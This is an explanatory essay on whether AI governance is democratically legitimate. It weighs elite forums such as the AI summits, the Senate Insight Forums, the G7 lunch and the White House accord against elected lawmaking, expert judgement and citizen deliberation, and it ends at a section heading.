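# Is AI governance democratically legitimate? Elite policy forums and the role of citizen deliberation

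## Who decides about advanced AI, and what makes a decision democratically legitimate

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements that guide how artificial intelligence is developed and used. A decision about AI is democratically legitimate when the people subject to it authorised it, could influence it and can hold the decision-makers to account. Legitimacy matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because a few companies build these systems and they affect people in nearly every country.

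Critics say that companies, officials and experts settle the important questions about advanced AI among themselves. Others reply that elected governments with expert advice are legitimate enough. Some reformers want ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, to study the issues and be heard, while sceptics suspect that such exercises, without power, mostly make the existing decision-makers look legitimate. Much of the disagreement is over the factual question of whether involving citizens has changed what companies and governments do.

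### Where the decisions happen

Companies make the earliest decisions about advanced AI. A developer chooses how large a model to train and on what data, and outsiders seldom learn of these choices before training is finished. The developer also decides when a model is fit for release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, lists the levels of dangerous capability that require safeguards before release. The company's own staff assess whether a model has reached those levels, and its leaders make the final decision. Developers also write documents setting out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) sees such rulebooks as a kind of public authority that never went through the ordinary channels of public authorisation.

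Governments use laws, executive orders and voluntary commitments to govern AI. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Colorado repealed and replaced its landmark AI law. Rose (2026), an IBM employee writing in a personal capacity, takes this as a sign that policymakers are always trying to catch up with the technology in the opinion piece *Toward Representative AI Governance*. Executive orders are quicker to issue and to revoke. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report safety test results to the US government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits.

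That promise came out of one of a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and reached New Delhi in February 2026. The summit declarations are not binding, and governments can decline to sign them, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025. Standards bodies get far less attention. The European organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting the technical standards for the EU's AI Act, and once the EU officially adopts a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. So a committee of engineers and company delegates may end up deciding what a legal phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" requires in practice.

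One rule can pass through all of these places. A company drafts a safety limit for itself and repeats it as a pledge at a summit. A parliament then writes something similar into law, and the company sends staff to the committee that works out how to measure it. By then it is hard to identify who made the decision and hold them to account.

### Being rightful and seeming rightful

Legitimacy has two meanings, which people easily confuse when arguing about AI. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. Surveys can measure this belief, often called perceived legitimacy, but cannot determine whether it is correct. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people who disagree about whether the World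 Trade Organization is legitimate are seldom disagreeing about what others think of it.

A right to rule gives the people under the rules what philosophers call a content-independent reason to comply. For example, a club member who agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow them whether or not she thinks a particular rule is good. Saying that an institution has a right to rule is a weaker claim than saying that it is just. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately separate the two because people disagree about justice, and if they supported only perfectly just institutions, they would have few left with which to pursue it.

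Abiri uses the sociological meaning to separate legitimacy from alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals safely. The test case is social media, where platforms let far more people publish and organise, but the public still came to question a few firms' right to set the terms of online speech. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. Rose describes something like the start of one in the United States, where nearly eight in ten people think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, while trust in both the federal government and technology executives has collapsed.

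An authority can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. People may accept an authority that has no right to its power, perhaps because they have heard only one side, and they may distrust one that does have that right. So if citizens trust a company more after it invites them to discuss its models, its perceived legitimacy has risen, but it may have no better claim to decide than before.

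### Input, output and what happens in between

The usual terms for discussing what makes a decision democratically legitimate come from the study of the European Union. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) asked what could give people a moral duty to obey collective decisions that go against their own preferences. He found two answers in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy, the "by" part, means that binding decisions should grow out of the authentic preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy, the "for" part, means that decisions should serve the common interest and deal with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve.

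Output legitimacy therefore covers both good results and, for Scharpf, the arrangements that stop office-holders from serving themselves or their clients, such as individual rights, independent courts and other checks. Input legitimacy tacitly requires a majority and the minority it binds to see themselves as one political community, so that the minority can trust the majority to care about its welfare. The European Union struggles to meet this condition, and the users of an AI model in well over a hundred countries are much further from meeting it.

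In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) makes two points that matter for AI. He argues that the need for legitimation grows with the interests at stake, so a policy that touches life, liberty or property needs a stronger justification than one that leaves nearly everybody better off. He also describes how democracies use unelected experts while keeping elected bodies in control. An independent central bank or regulator makes real policy choices, but under a law that fixes its purposes and means, and a legislature can reverse its choices or end its independence. Scharpf also holds that strength in one dimension of legitimacy never fully makes up for weakness in another.

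In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt argued that scholars had treated the governing process between participation and results as a black box, and she called the quality of that process throughput legitimacy. She judges it by whether the process works, whether officials must answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see what is going on, and whether the process is open to civil society groups in a balanced way. In her account, good results may partly make up for limited participation, but a fair process will not make people accept a bad policy, while a corrupt or biased process can discredit even a good one.

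This asymmetry is a claim about how the public reacts. Schmidt offers it as theory and says she is not measuring the EU's legitimacy. The claim seems plausible, but establishing it would take surveys or experiments. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, add that the virtues of a good process can conflict. Opening a process to more groups may bring in mostly one kind of participant, such as business, and greater transparency may reveal how few people were included.

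How legitimate Meta's Oversight Board appears, as a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, depends heavily on the dimension of legitimacy being judged. Rose, who used to work at Meta, regards the board as proof that independent experts can settle matters a company struggles with. Abiri grants that such procedures can curb arbitrary decisions, but objects that they justify *how* the company uses its power and not why it should have that power. Both may be right, because Rose is praising throughput while Abiri is criticizing input.

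### A standard for decisions with no single electorate

All this assumes that rulers answer to a people. Those who make decisions about frontier AI often answer to no such people. The closest thing to a worked-out standard for such cases is the one Buchanan and Keohane wrote for bodies like the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council.

They begin by rejecting some simpler tests. State consent fails because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is a better test but still insufficient. A small democracy can hardly stay out of the world trading system, so its consent is barely voluntary. Voters are also so far removed from international officials that the popular will has little influence on what those officials do, and democratic governments tend to neglect the foreigners their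 choices affect. A world democracy would need a worldwide public that regularly debates its common affairs, and no such public exists.

Buchanan and Keohane instead propose a "Complex Standard", which strongly presumes that a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states and adds three substantive tests. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, which at a minimum means respecting the least controversial human rights. It must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver significantly better. And its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals. In their view, the more an institution satisfies these criteria, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

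Outsiders usually cannot check any of this for themselves, so the remaining part of the standard requires the institution to give them the information they need to judge it. It must also justify its more controversial policies in public and allow challenges both to its performance and to the terms on which it is judged. Accountability alone is not enough. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank was long highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. They compare an institution that persistently withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let the buyer's mechanic look under the bonnet, so the buyer may fairly assume the worst. They concede that openness has drawbacks, since negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture.

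Buchanan and Keohane's standard fits AI governance only loosely. They had in mind institutions that states created and whose rules carry consequences. A summit declaration carries no penalty, and a company can offer a model worldwide without any state's consent. Their demand for information is the easiest to apply to AI because it depends least on who set up the institution.

### A good decision made behind closed doors

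Suppose four AI companies and officials from two governments meet privately and agree that none of the companies will release a model that scores above a certain threshold on a test of how much it helps with making biological weapons. They do not announce the agreement. Three years later, a developer outside the agreement releases such a model, people are harmed, and nearly everyone concludes that the threshold was in the right place.

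The decision does well on output because it served a common interest that no company could have secured alone. But if the four companies had also picked a test that happened to shut out a smaller rival, Scharpf's safeguards against self-serving rulers would have failed, however wise the number. The decision is weak on input. The officials work for ministers who answer to voters, which gives it some authorisation from two electorates, but it has none from the rest of the world or through the companies. It fails almost completely on throughput because nobody outside the room could see the reasons, object to them or hold anyone responsible.

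Another problem is that a good outcome can justify a decision only in hindsight, which is little help to people who must decide at the time whether to go along with it. During those three years, no one could know that the threshold was wise, and a researcher who wanted the withheld model had only the word of people she had never heard of.

People who care most about results may still call the agreement legitimate, and may add that publishing the test would have helped the wrong readers. People who care most about participation will call it a usurpation that turned out well. If a parliament had passed a law telling the officials to set such thresholds, and had kept the power to repeal it, the arrangement would look much like Scharpf's central bank, at least for that parliament's citizens. The public might or might not accept the agreement on learning of it, but that is a question of perceived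 legitimacy, which is separate.

### How the public can take part

Proposals for involving the public in these decisions differ in who takes part, whether participants learn about and discuss the issues, and whether anyone has to act on the result.

| Form | Who takes part | Learning and discussion | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample that resembles the population | None; people answer on the spot | No |
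| Public consultation | Anyone who chooses to respond | Respondents may read a draft; they rarely meet | No, though officials may have a legal duty to consider the responses |
| Seats for organised groups | Delegates of companies, unions, charities or universities | Plenty, mostly among people who know the subject | Advice on most committees, a vote on some |
| Mini-public | Ordinary people chosen by lottery | Briefings from experts, then group discussion | Usually not |
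| Referendum | Every eligible voter who turns out | A public campaign, with no organised discussion | In some countries and on some questions |

A mini-public is the least familiar of these. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a randomly selected group, similar in make-up to the wider population, whose members learn about a policy question and discuss it at length before writing joint recommendations. The larger ones, which meet over several days or weekends, are called citizens' assemblies. A deliberative poll combines two rows of the table. Researchers survey a random sample, brief its members, let them talk in small groups, and then survey them again to see how their views have changed.

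These forms are easy to confuse in news reports, where "the public was consulted" can mean almost any of them. Comments on a draft law come only from people motivated enough to write, some of whom are paid to do so. A poll avoids that bias, but respondents may never have thought about the subject. Seats for organised groups are closer to what Schmidt calls governing *with* the people, and the contested question there is the balance between business and everyone else.

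How much influence the organisers offer is a further question, and the International Association for Public Participation, a practitioners' body known as IAP2, has a widely used scale for it. The scale dates from 1998. In its current wording, IAP2 (2018) defines five levels by the promise that the organiser makes to the public:

- **Inform:** the organiser will keep people informed.
- **Consult:** the organiser will also listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the public's input influenced the decision.
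- **Involve:** the organiser will work with people throughout, so that their concerns shape the options.
- **Collaborate:** people help to develop the options and pick the preferred one, and the organiser will follow their advice "to the maximum extent possible".
- **Empower:** "We will implement what you decide."

An older IAP2 version of the scale lists surveys, public comment and public meetings as typical tools of the "consult" level. Mini-publics do not belong to any one level, because the same assembly could only advise a ministry or could make the final decision, depending on what the ministry promised beforehand. A weakness of the scale is that it sorts exercises by what organisers promise. An organiser who promises to follow advice as far as possible still judges what is possible, so we can tell whether the promise meant much only by looking at what happened afterwards.

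IAP2 has been revising the scale. A survey by IAP2 (2026) invited comments on the proposed changes until 17 June. The final recommendations went to the association in late July, according to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), a blog post by a consultant who took part in the work. The recommendations would remove "inform" from the levels, on the grounds that one-way communication gives nobody any influence over a decision. The association had not adopted them when the consultant wrote the post.

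To inform the public about the private release threshold, officials would publish the number. To consult the public, they would publish a draft, invite comments and explain what they had changed. To involve the public, they would start those conversations while the options were still open, and to collaborate, they would let a citizens' panel help choose among them. To empower the public, they would let the panel set the threshold itself, and a company would have to withhold any finished model on the wrong side of it.

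## The argument that companies and officials dominate AI policy forums

Critics who call AI governance undemocratic usually begin with who gets invited. Since 2023, governments have held a series of prominent meetings on AI, attended mostly by ministers, company executives and specialists. The critics argue that attendees set the agenda, that the agenda determines which harms are taken seriously, and that outsiders cannot contest discussions they never see. They have made this case mostly in open letters, opinion essays and politicians' statements. The evidence for it is uneven, and some guest lists are less one-sided than the critics suggest.

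### Who was in the room

The US Senate's AI Insight Forums have the fullest attendance record. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, decided that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He and three colleagues from both parties hosted nine private sessions between September and December, with 165 guests in total, according to Fortune (2023). The first session, on 13 September, included Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The press and public had no access, according to VentureBeat. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described the guests as mainly industry officials with "a sliver of civil society groups". Some lawmakers and observers worried that future rules would favour the companies as a result.

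The balance was better than that over the series as a whole. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 108 guests after six forums. Industry was the largest group, with 44 guests, but fell short of a majority. Nearly 40 guests came from civil society and 14 from universities. Civil society here includes think tanks and trade unions as well as campaign groups, so these guests were not necessarily all critics of the industry.

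The mix of guests also changed with the topic. At the ninth forum, on national security, many guests came from technology and defence firms, and Miller found only two civil society groups and one union among the 21 guests. Hardly anyone at the last five forums came as an ordinary member of the public. The guest lists give an organisation and a title for almost everyone, and the few exceptions include a retired colonel who writes books and a musician with a YouTube channel.

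Schumer defended the format by saying he wanted the best people talking to one another while senators and their staff listened. The four hosts, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, wrote that each forum aimed to include unions, civil rights leaders and academics alongside companies of all sizes. They also published the guests' names and links to their written statements. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* adds that early coverage focused on the famous names. Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, also attended. But some senators disliked the closed doors and the rule that barred them from making remarks or asking questions. The published statements show what each guest submitted but not how the senators responded.

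The summit at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November 2023, was smaller and more diplomatic. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported a planned, roughly even split between cabinet ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society representatives. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 "industry and related organisations" on the published guest list. Of these, 34 were technology companies, and half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. But the civil society section of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both critical of big technology companies.

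Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, says it coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, summarised the letter for Connected by Data as a complaint that the government had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most and that the summit was a "closed door event" dominated by large technology companies. The signatories called civil society's involvement selective and limited. In a passage reproduced by Ekklesia, they also objected that the companies building frontier systems were now trying to shape the rules for those systems.

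The UK government (2023) had described the summit beforehand as a meeting of a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives who had already thought about frontier AI, and as the start of a longer conversation. Matt Clifford, who helped to plan it, said attendance was limited to about 100 people because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion. Other people could go to the AI Fringe, a separate series of events in London and around the country that included a wider range of voices and subjects. Connected by Data, which had helped to organise the protest letter, also helped to edit the Fringe's report.

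These replies carry some weight. A minister told the UK Parliament that 28 governments signed the summit's declaration, and Buchanan and Keohane concede that negotiators posture when they bargain in public, which applies here. But diplomacy explains why the summit met in private better than it explains why 40 industry organisations attended, since companies do not sign declarations between states. To justify their presence, the government needed a further argument, that the companies knew things about frontier AI that ministers did not.

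The evidence on the Paris and New Delhi summits is thinner. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, complained that the organisers of the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, had included very few public voices. They wrote that civil society groups had little influence and that almost all the attention went to economic growth. They give no headcount, and both had a stake in the answer because they were helping to set up a global citizens' assembly. They do credit France with one concession, a new initiative called Current AI that is meant to give some attention to public participation.

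The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) places the American delegation alongside heads of state, foreign ministers and business leaders in New Delhi in February 2026. As a press release about one delegation, it is weak evidence of who attended, but better evidence of what the delegation came to say. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used his remarks to reject global governance of AI in favour of national "sovereignty". That matters for the critics' case because someone in Kenya or Peru who objects to an American model has few ways to raise the objection except through her own government's place at such a meeting.

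Company heads were far more prominent at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. On 17 June 2026 the leaders of seven large democracies held a working lunch on AI with more than a dozen company heads. Newsday (2026) names the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Meta's chief AI officer, and the heads of smaller developers such as France's Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI. The organisers kept the press out. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that President Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and President Macron between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Altman also met one-to-one with many heads of state. Neither outlet mentions a trade union or consumer group at the lunch.

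Rebecca Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, described the lunch as "a conversation between the powerful and the more powerful". Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. She contrasted the lunch with the United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI. All 193 member states set up the panel by resolution, and it has 40 researchers from different regions.

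Kirton (2026) argued for the invitations in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* a day before the lunch. He wrote that no G7 leader is an expert on AI and that Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed how vulnerable their governments' computer systems were, so they needed to hear from the people who build such models. By his count, the lunch was only the second time in 52 years that G7 leaders had met company representatives in a formal summit session. Altman himself made part of the critics' argument there. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and asked for an international forum to set standards for testing. His proposed forum was for governments and experts, although he also said that society as a whole should shape the technology.

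The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's official name for AI, followed on 29 September 2026. More than a dozen technology leaders met the president, and six signed, on behalf of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (2026) lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who attended but did not sign. Each signatory is to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the arrangement. No court can enforce these commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

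Critics attacked both the closed meeting and the voluntary accord. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) quotes Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, on "another closed-door meeting" that left the public not knowing what the men inside had agreed. Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary "Self-Policing" Accord* (2026) cites Maurice Mitchell of the Working Families Party, a small left-wing party, as saying that nobody can trust the industry to regulate itself.

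The accord's supporters disagree about how much it settles. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the president's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the text only "a start". The signatories accepted in writing that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Administration officials have since followed up on the accord, mostly with the same companies. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, would lead the work. On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the six companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external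 auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and outsiders can at least check whether they meet those deadlines.

### From the guest list to the harms that count

Critics think that who attends these forums shapes what gets discussed, and the ninth Insight Forum is probably their best example. Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in his short opening remarks. He then asked Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, the first few questions, which were about developing AI for defence and intelligence. Schmidt and most of the other industry guests called for more government money. By Miller's account, there was little discussion of whether the government should spend more on military AI at all, or what could go wrong if it did. Matthew Biggs, who leads a union of professional and technical engineers,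 the only union represented, objected to the talk of "big bets" with billions of dollars of public money.

But Schumer chose the subject and the framing before any guest had spoken. Similarly, the British government settled on frontier AI for Bletchley and then invited people who had already thought about it. In both cases, officials seem to have chosen guests to suit the agenda at least as much as the guests shaped it. This shifts some of the blame from companies to officials, but the public had no say in the subject either way. Companies may have influenced the officials earlier, and studies of lobbying could help show whether they did.

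The accord is stronger evidence for the first step of the argument, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop the industry's standards themselves. But companies and officials are not a single bloc. In the week before the G7 lunch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline under protest. Both sides of the dispute were powerful, and people in other countries who lost access had no part in it.

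The second step concerns which harms make it onto the agenda. The Bletchley signatories thought the summit dwelt too much on remote "existential risks" and too little on the harm AI was already doing to people. Guests at the eighth Insight Forum, on "doomsday scenarios", had a similar dispute. Schumer asked all seventeen to give their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, in thirty seconds or less. Okezue Bell, president of an organisation called Fidutam, argued that present harms such as discrimination and disinformation could grow into large ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that the guests who put the probability of catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI, and that he was a little surprised senators had invited them.

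The Bletchley signatories and Russell both suspected that money was shaping the list of harms, but in opposite ways. The signatories thought the companies gained from talk of distant catastrophe, whereas Russell saw people from the industry deny any risk of catastrophe. Different firms may well want different things. But if emphasizing catastrophe and denying its risk both count as evidence of industry influence, no agenda could count as evidence against it, so the critics would need to say which firms wanted which harms left out.

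The EU's AI Act gives critics a more concrete example. Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, opens with Franciska Manuputty, a single mother in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authorities, relying on an algorithm, wrongly accused her of childcare benefits fraud and ordered her to repay €30,000, which left her dependent on food banks and at risk of eviction. The country's data protection authority later found that the system had illegally used nationality as a variable. Alrawi argues that the Act's drafters consulted in ways that ordinary citizens could hardly use, listened to industry associations such as DigitalEurope, and turned social harms into technical problems. On this account, someone like Manuputty has no obvious opportunity to say that the rules miss what happened to her. The piece is an opinion essay that relies on other people's research for its claims about lobbying.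 The Dutch scandal also came before the Act, so it illustrates what is at stake in such a law but doesn't show that the drafters ignored the scandal.

The third step is about contesting decisions, and here the forums differ a good deal. Anyone can read the accord, which Trump posted online, and the statements that guests gave to the Senate. The public knows the main remarks that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis made at the G7 lunch because Axios confirmed them, but the speakers would probably be glad to see those remarks in print. Nobody outside knows what the leaders asked for in return, or what anyone refused. Buchanan and Keohane wanted institutions to give outsiders enough information to judge them, and a published list of auditing duties meets that test better than the lunch does.

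### "We Must Act Now"

Some critics find the same attitude in documents released to the public. On 13 July 2026, a group of economists published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now", warning that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories and names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. More than 200 people signed, according to Lichtenberg (2026), including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

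The signatories called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI in a direction that "benefits society". The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, points out that society appears just once in the text, as a beneficiary rather than a participant. She agrees with the warning and its urgency, but asks who the "we" in the text's title refers to.

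Landemore finds the same assumption in two widely discussed forecasts. "AI 2027", published in April 2025, describes a race to superintelligence in which the public is a population that elites must protect from catastrophe. In "Europe 2031", published in June 2026, the public is at best an audience to mobilise behind a plan made in Brussels and company boardrooms. She says neither group of writers asks what ordinary people want from the technology or suggests a way to find out.

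The signatories asked these three groups to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" for AI, which goes well beyond research, and Landemore's objection to that seems right. Her answer is unsurprising, since she is a prominent designer of citizens' assemblies. In the statement's defense, one could say that four sentences cannot mention everybody. Economists who urge their own profession to study a problem are also not claiming the right to settle it. Korinek compared the situation to driving in fog, and Lichtenberg read the statement largely as an admission that economists do not know what is coming.

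### Whether the people in the room want something different

A forum's narrow membership would matter less if its members wanted roughly what everyone else wants. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the hopes and fears of 100 influential people in AI with those of 330 members of the US public. The 100 came from a list that *Time* magazine published in 2023. A third of them held top executive posts and 11% were billionaires, but the list also included academics and artists. The researchers drew this group's views from interviews printed in *Time*. They recruited the public sample through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and matched it to the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning.

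Participants first wrote down their own hopes and fears about AI, then browsed the influencers' views. Next, they voted on ten random pairs of statements from a set of 40 supplied by the influencers, choosing the one in each pair they would rather see money spent on. Moreira and colleagues used the resulting ranking to calculate a misalignment score for each group of influencers, based on how high its concerns ranked. A score of 0 means complete agreement with the public, 0.5 is the score expected by chance, and 1 means complete disagreement.

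Influencers under 38 matched the public most closely, followed by academics and people who were not billionaires. Older influencers were the furthest away, and billionaires and people working in Silicon Valley also tended to match poorly. Women and people of colour among the influencers were a poor match for women and people of colour in the public sample, so inviting a more diverse set of prominent people may not make a summit more representative.

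Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears losing control of AI, while influencers stress regulation and see more benefits, but their counts suggest a milder contrast. In both groups, job losses were the most common theme and irresponsible use of AI was the third most common. The public talked more about medicine, everyday productivity and misinformation, while influencers talked more about privacy, innovation and conflict between countries. The participants were slightly more hopeful than fearful, with an average of 0.8 on a scale from −10 to 10.

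Participants could vote only on statements that came from influencers, and only after reading some of the influencers' views, so a worry that no influencer had voiced could not receive votes. The real gap may therefore be wider than the measured one. The researchers also suspect that influencers talk about regulation to draw attention away from making money, but published interviews cannot establish a motive.

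The findings also challenge some of the critics. The Bletchley signatories dismissed catastrophic risks from frontier AI as speculation, yet some of the Americans in this sample feared AI that nobody can control. Campaigners have their own priorities, so including more of them in a summit would widen the range of views but not necessarily represent the public's. The gap with public opinion looks clearer on regulation itself. Most Americans in the polling that Rose cites thought government regulation was urgent, while Trump praised the companies that signed his accord for their "tremendous self-policing".

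## The argument that elected governments and experts are legitimate enough

Defenders of the present arrangements reply that who was invited is a poor test of legitimacy. The national leaders at the G7 lunch owed their jobs to elections, and voters can remove them. On this view, the leaders may consult whomever they like, including company heads, because they remain responsible for what follows. Defenders also doubt that AI needs more public participation than medicines or banking, which elected governments regulate through expert agencies without asking ordinary people to settle the details.

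### Laws that elected politicians have passed

The European Union's AI Act went through the ordinary legislative process. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and national ministers then negotiated the text with the directly elected European Parliament, which approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after the original proposal, as such models became more important.

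In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. Elected politicians disagreed in public, took expert advice and compromised, and Californians who dislike the result know which politicians are responsible.

However, both laws rely on documents that the companies write. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. In Europe, a developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework that meets certain criteria.

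*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks relied on undefined words such as "severe", and most described important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider".

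Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises against a standard the companies had never agreed to, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless. But vague promises weaken the Californian law. A court would struggle to find that a company had broken a promise to consider something, and a company that makes precise promises risks more fines than one that stays vague. The European criteria leave less room for vague promises. California's elected politicians required companies to make promises but let the companies decide most of what to promise.

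Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Defenders can answer that leaving an activity unregulated is also a political choice, and that American voters had a chance to object in the 2026 midterm elections. This is a fair answer for most products, because people in a free society need no permission to do what the law does not forbid. It is less convincing when a company's choice creates risks for people who never bought or used the product. Unlike Scharpf's central bank, a developer has no legal mandate, and no legislature can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

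### What experts can and cannot settle

The defence's most intuitive argument is probably the need for expertise. It takes biologists and security specialists to judge whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and some of their evidence must stay secret for safety. If testers find a problem a few days before a planned release, there is no time for a parliamentary debate, let alone a citizens' assembly.

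The case for relying on experts is stronger for some stages of risk management than for others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual stages. Analysts estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, someone separately sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and the organisation compares the two. Technical knowledge is essential for the estimate, and it helps with the criteria because a limit that nobody can measure is useless. But a biologist has no special authority to say how much danger to strangers is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research.

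Companies have already had to make that kind of judgement. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers released new models in 2025, with added safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. That may well have been the right decision, but the test results did not determine it. Under the promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul, the companies themselves define the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" (quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

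*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, makes a similar division. The public would determine an acceptable failure rate for each high-risk use of AI, and standards bodies would turn that rate into technical requirements. Neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves could choose the rate. But the proposal's precedent for public deliberation is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Experts set that limit by consensus, without a vote by passengers, and few passengers seem to object.

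Aviation is therefore a good example for the defence, but its regulators could check their limits against a long record of accidents, and nearly everyone agreed on what counted as a failure. AI for emergency response and urgent medical triage has no such record, and society has not yet agreed on how often it may make mistakes.

The need for speed and secrecy also justifies only limited departures from democratic control. A legislature cannot meet in time to rule on a particular model, but it can decide in advance who may stop a release and on what grounds. Parliaments already have committees that examine secret intelligence work on the public's behalf. So an urgent, classified decision can still follow a standard that elected representatives set publicly, and the case that governments and experts are legitimate enough is strongest where such a standard exists.

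The *International AI Safety Report* is an attempt to confine experts to the facts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations. But its writers still had to choose which topics to cover. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues consulted widely before making this change and say that the narrower scope complements other work, such as that of the UN's scientific panel. This division of labour is sensible, but people who mainly worry that a biased algorithm will reject their job applications would have good reason to want a say in it.

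### Whether good results are enough

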